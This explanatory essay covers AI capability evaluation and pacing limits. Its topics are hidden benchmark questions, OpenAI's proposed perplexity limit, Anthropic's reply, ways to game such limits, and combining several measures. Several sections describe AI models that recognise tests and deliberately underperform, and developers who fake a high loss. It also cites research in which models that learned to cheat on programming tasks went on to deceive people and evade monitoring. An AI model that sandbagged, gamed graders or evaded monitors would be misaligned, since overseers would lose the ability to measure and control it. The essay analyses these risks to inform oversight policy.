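1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 68%

The penalty for failing has to be large enough to make the gamble unattractive. A ranking from any single round will also be noisier than one based on all 20 attributes.

Evaluators can also see which public scores are inflated if each attribute has equally hard public and hidden questions. This works only if no developer, including one that paid for the benchmark, can see the hidden questions.

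Hidden questions offer less protection against training for the test task. Where developers allow it, giving every model the same practice before testing addresses this without secrecy. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) finds that this approach leads to a ranking by underlying quality in its model of competing developers.

Evaluators can reduce the drawbacks of secrecy by publishing questions once they have stopped using them. Outsiders could then look for errors and check whether the test measured what it was meant to measure. Developers would also learn more about the usual kinds of task, so the evaluator would have to keep adding new kinds. Before questions are published, an independent auditor could inspect them and a record of who has had access to them.

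## Capability measures used as limits

Customers and investors reward high scores, so evaluators mostly worry about scores that are too high. The incentive reverses when developers may not train or release a model that scores above a certain level. A developer then gains by making its model look weaker than it is, or by improving it in ways the score doesn't reflect.

Evaluators would then have to look for models that do worse on the limiting test than their other results predict. A developer could skip the fine-tuning that teaches a model the test's format, or train it to decline hard questions, and restore the missing ability afterwards. Giving every model the same practice before the test would also help, because it would bring back much of what the developer had left out.

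If a capability limit used the benchmarks that appear in launch announcements, a developer that scored low to stay under the limit would lose sales. The incentive to score high would therefore partly offset the incentive to score low. Perplexity, the measure that OpenAI proposed in November 2026, lacks this protection because buyers hardly ever see it.

### What perplexity measures

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

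loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

perplexity = e^loss

Lower perplexity means better predictions. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens, and its loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Developers usually quote the loss, also called log-perplexity, and measure it after pretraining but before reinforcement learning.

The figure depends on the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Suppose two models both give the word "unbelievable" a probability of 1/8. One model's tokenizer treats the word as a single token, so the loss per token is ln 8 ≈ 2.08. The other tokenizer splits it into "un", "believ" and "able", and the model gives each piece a probability of 1/2. These multiply to 1/8, so the prediction is equally good, but the loss per token is ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

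Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit on the loss per token would stop Anthropic sooner. OpenAI employees replied that this was easy to adjust for. For instance, dividing the loss by letters instead of tokens gives about 0.17 for both example models.

A fair comparison of losses also requires measuring them on the same text. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the two companies' losses fall but not the losses themselves.

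### OpenAI's case for a common limit

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argues that a model's intelligence comes mostly from learning to predict a huge body of text, and that other methods mainly harness that intelligence. He therefore expects surprising new abilities to appear as loss falls. If he is right, loss could give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test for, which an ordinary benchmark can't do.

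Pachocki's evidence comes from OpenAI's own models. *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, the level at which reasoning in writing became productive for models. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw what Pachocki calls transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. He expects more between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be.

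These are a few thresholds that one company identified in hindsight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the data but notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress between the two must have come from later stages of training. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected the shape of OpenAI's curve was a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but says OpenAI admits it had little unseen text to test the models on.

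Pachocki proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. One example he gives is a successor to today's monitors that read a model's written reasoning, which he expects to become less reliable. He concedes four difficulties:

- It is hard to compare losses between companies.
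- A given loss doesn't correspond to any test result that people could act on.
- Loss misses advances made outside pretraining.
- Nobody knows how low it can go.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, backed capability limits on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin (2026) observes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they don't specify where this limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it.

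### Anthropic's reply

On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer responded by publishing his company's model losses and offering to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Such forecasts might also let a developer see that it was approaching a limit. But he gives three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss.

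One is that loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compares loss with AECI, Anthropic's index of overall capability. These are the figures for four OpenAI models, as oaoage lists them:

| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher on the index. Anthropic's models show the same problem, since Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but index scores of 130, 133 and 140.

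A developer can also change the number through its choice of training methods or test format. A low loss on unseen text is difficult to fake, but a high one is easy. Suppose a developer alters a model with a loss of 0.68 so that it always gives 20% of its probability to a meaningless token that never appears in real text. Every other probability shrinks to 80% of its former value, and the loss rises by −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22, to 0.90. The model now looks about as weak as GPT-4, but software that ignores the meaningless token would restore its original predictions exactly.

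An auditor who could inspect the model would notice this trick, but subtler ones may exist. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that developers could surely raise perplexity while barely harming the abilities they care about. Davidmanheim agreed that a developer could sabotage its results on a particular dataset, but thought most other plausible measures were even easier to game.

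Kaplan's remaining objection is that developers under the limit would put more work into reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous because it can teach models to exploit their graders. 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, connects this to Anthropic research from November 2025, in which models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring.

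Kaplan would instead combine measures of a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This overlaps with OpenAI's position, since Pachocki also wrote of "other measurements". Kaplan and Pachocki mainly disagree about how much should depend on loss. Kaplan's measures cover more of what matters, but they are probably harder to measure precisely. For example, two companies could easily disagree about how much AI has sped up their research.

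Both companies have commercial interests in how a limit works. OpenAI says that pausing its most capable training in September came at a "real competitive cost", and a shared limit would stop rivals from gaining ground during such pauses. OpenAI would also benefit if nobody corrected for Anthropic's tokenizer. Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, so a limit that delayed its models could be expensive, and a broader set of measures might take longer to agree on. Both companies also gave something up by publishing their pretraining losses, which show competitors how their training is going. These interests are a good reason to let a third party choose and run the test, though they don't show that either proposal is insincere.

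### Progress at a fixed perplexity

How much would a limit on perplexity slow AI down if developers were free to improve everything else? Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, made an estimate from 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured the perplexity of each one's base model. The text was newer than anything the models had trained on, and he corrected for differences between tokenizers. He then fitted the equation

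capability = a + b × log-perplexity + c × release date

Capability is the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The coefficient c shows how much models improved each year at the same perplexity, which came to 6.9 points. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so

6.9 ÷ 13.3 ≈ 52%

with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%. At that pace, developers under a limit would need almost two years to make what would otherwise be one year's progress.

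The equation fits the data well, and the result was similar whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web pages or other text. He acknowledges that it is less clear whether the equation applies to the leading commercial models. OpenAI's models seem to have improved even faster relative to their perplexity, at least between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when perplexity barely changed.

The data also come from a period when nobody was limiting perplexity. Under a limit, developers would have more reason to work on reinforcement learning and on letting models reason for longer, so progress at a fixed perplexity might speed up. This is the problem Goodhart originally described. Ivanov therefore treats halving the speed of progress as the most a limit could achieve. But reinforcement learning might eventually stall without better base models, and then the limit would slow progress more.

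### Useful, but not the best option

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, considered a simple version of the proposal, in which developers would train no model with a lower perplexity for at least the next few months. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) conclude in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that this would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing development.

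They are not very worried about comparing companies, because they think a third party could build a shared test dataset fairly easily. They are more worried about gaming. For example, a model that never writes the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on any text containing Z, because it gives that letter zero probability, yet it could still be extremely capable. To detect gaming, auditors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain the model briefly to bring out abilities that the company had hidden. Even then, it may be unclear what counts as gaming, because a company might have a good technical reason to change its tokenizer or train its models to predict several tokens at once.

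Larsen and colleagues also warn of an "overhang". Researchers would keep discovering better training methods during the limit, even if they couldn't yet use them fully. If the limit ended, or a company broke it, capability could jump to near where it would have been without the limit. Someone could also steal the unused methods. Letting developers continue with reinforcement learning makes the overhang somewhat smaller but leaves a way around the limit. Larsen and colleagues think today's base models may already be good enough for further training to produce an AI researcher better than any human.

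They still favour the proposal because even a temporary delay gives people more time, and because they expect people to notice blatant gaming and improve the standard. An overhang makes a limit harmful overall only if the harm from the later burst of progress outweighs the benefit of the delay.

The group's alternative is to limit the computing power that goes into AI research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they divide their computing power, have an independent auditor verify the figures, and then move computing power away from making models more capable. In one illustration, the share used for such research falls from 64% to 19%. This limit would not require measuring capability, but a company could still try to misreport research as something else, such as serving customers.

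### One limit or several

Adding measures can help a great deal if crossing any one limit stops development. Suppose developers had to stop once a model's loss fell below 0.89 or its AECI score rose above 145. The loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 and the AECI limit would have stopped o3, but either limit alone would have missed one of them. This rule works like a set of gates, except that it sets a maximum capability on each measure instead of a minimum.

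A limit on the average of several measures would be much weaker than a separate limit on each. Suppose an evaluator scores pretraining, overall capability and the speed-up of AI research from 0 to 100, and sets a limit of 70 on the average. A developer with scores of 60, 85 and 62 has an average of 69 and may continue. If it then uses a trick to make its pretraining score look like 30, the average drops to 59, and its other two scores can rise by a combined 33 points before the average reaches 70. If each measure had its own limit of 70, the score of 85 would stop the developer with or without the trick. Adding a limit also leaves the existing limits as strong as before, whereas adding a rewarded attribute takes a share of the reward from the existing attributes.

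Adding a limit helps only if the trick used to evade the existing limits doesn't also work on the new one. A finished model that recognizes tests and deliberately underperforms could score badly on every measure in Kaplan's list. Loss would be a useful addition because it is measured at an earlier stage of training, so later underperformance doesn't change it. Faking a high loss, in turn, wouldn't hide what the finished model can do.

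The price of several limits is more false alarms, in which a limit stops a model that is safe enough to continue. Suppose each measure has a 5% chance of wrongly stopping an acceptable model and a 30% chance of missing a dangerous one, and that the errors are independent:

| Number of measures | Chance of stopping an acceptable model | Chance of missing a dangerous one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 30% |
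| 3 | 14% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 23% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 40% | less than 0.001% |

Going from one measure to three prevents far more mistakes about dangerous models than going from three to ten, which mostly adds false alarms.

A false alarm delays a useful model and costs its developer money, and frequent false alarms would give companies a reason to abandon a voluntary agreement. Crossing a limit could trigger an independent review instead of an automatic stop, which would make each false alarm less harmful. But reviewers would face the kind of pressure that World Bank staff faced over China's ranking, so companies should agree on the rules for clearing a model before anyone sees its results.
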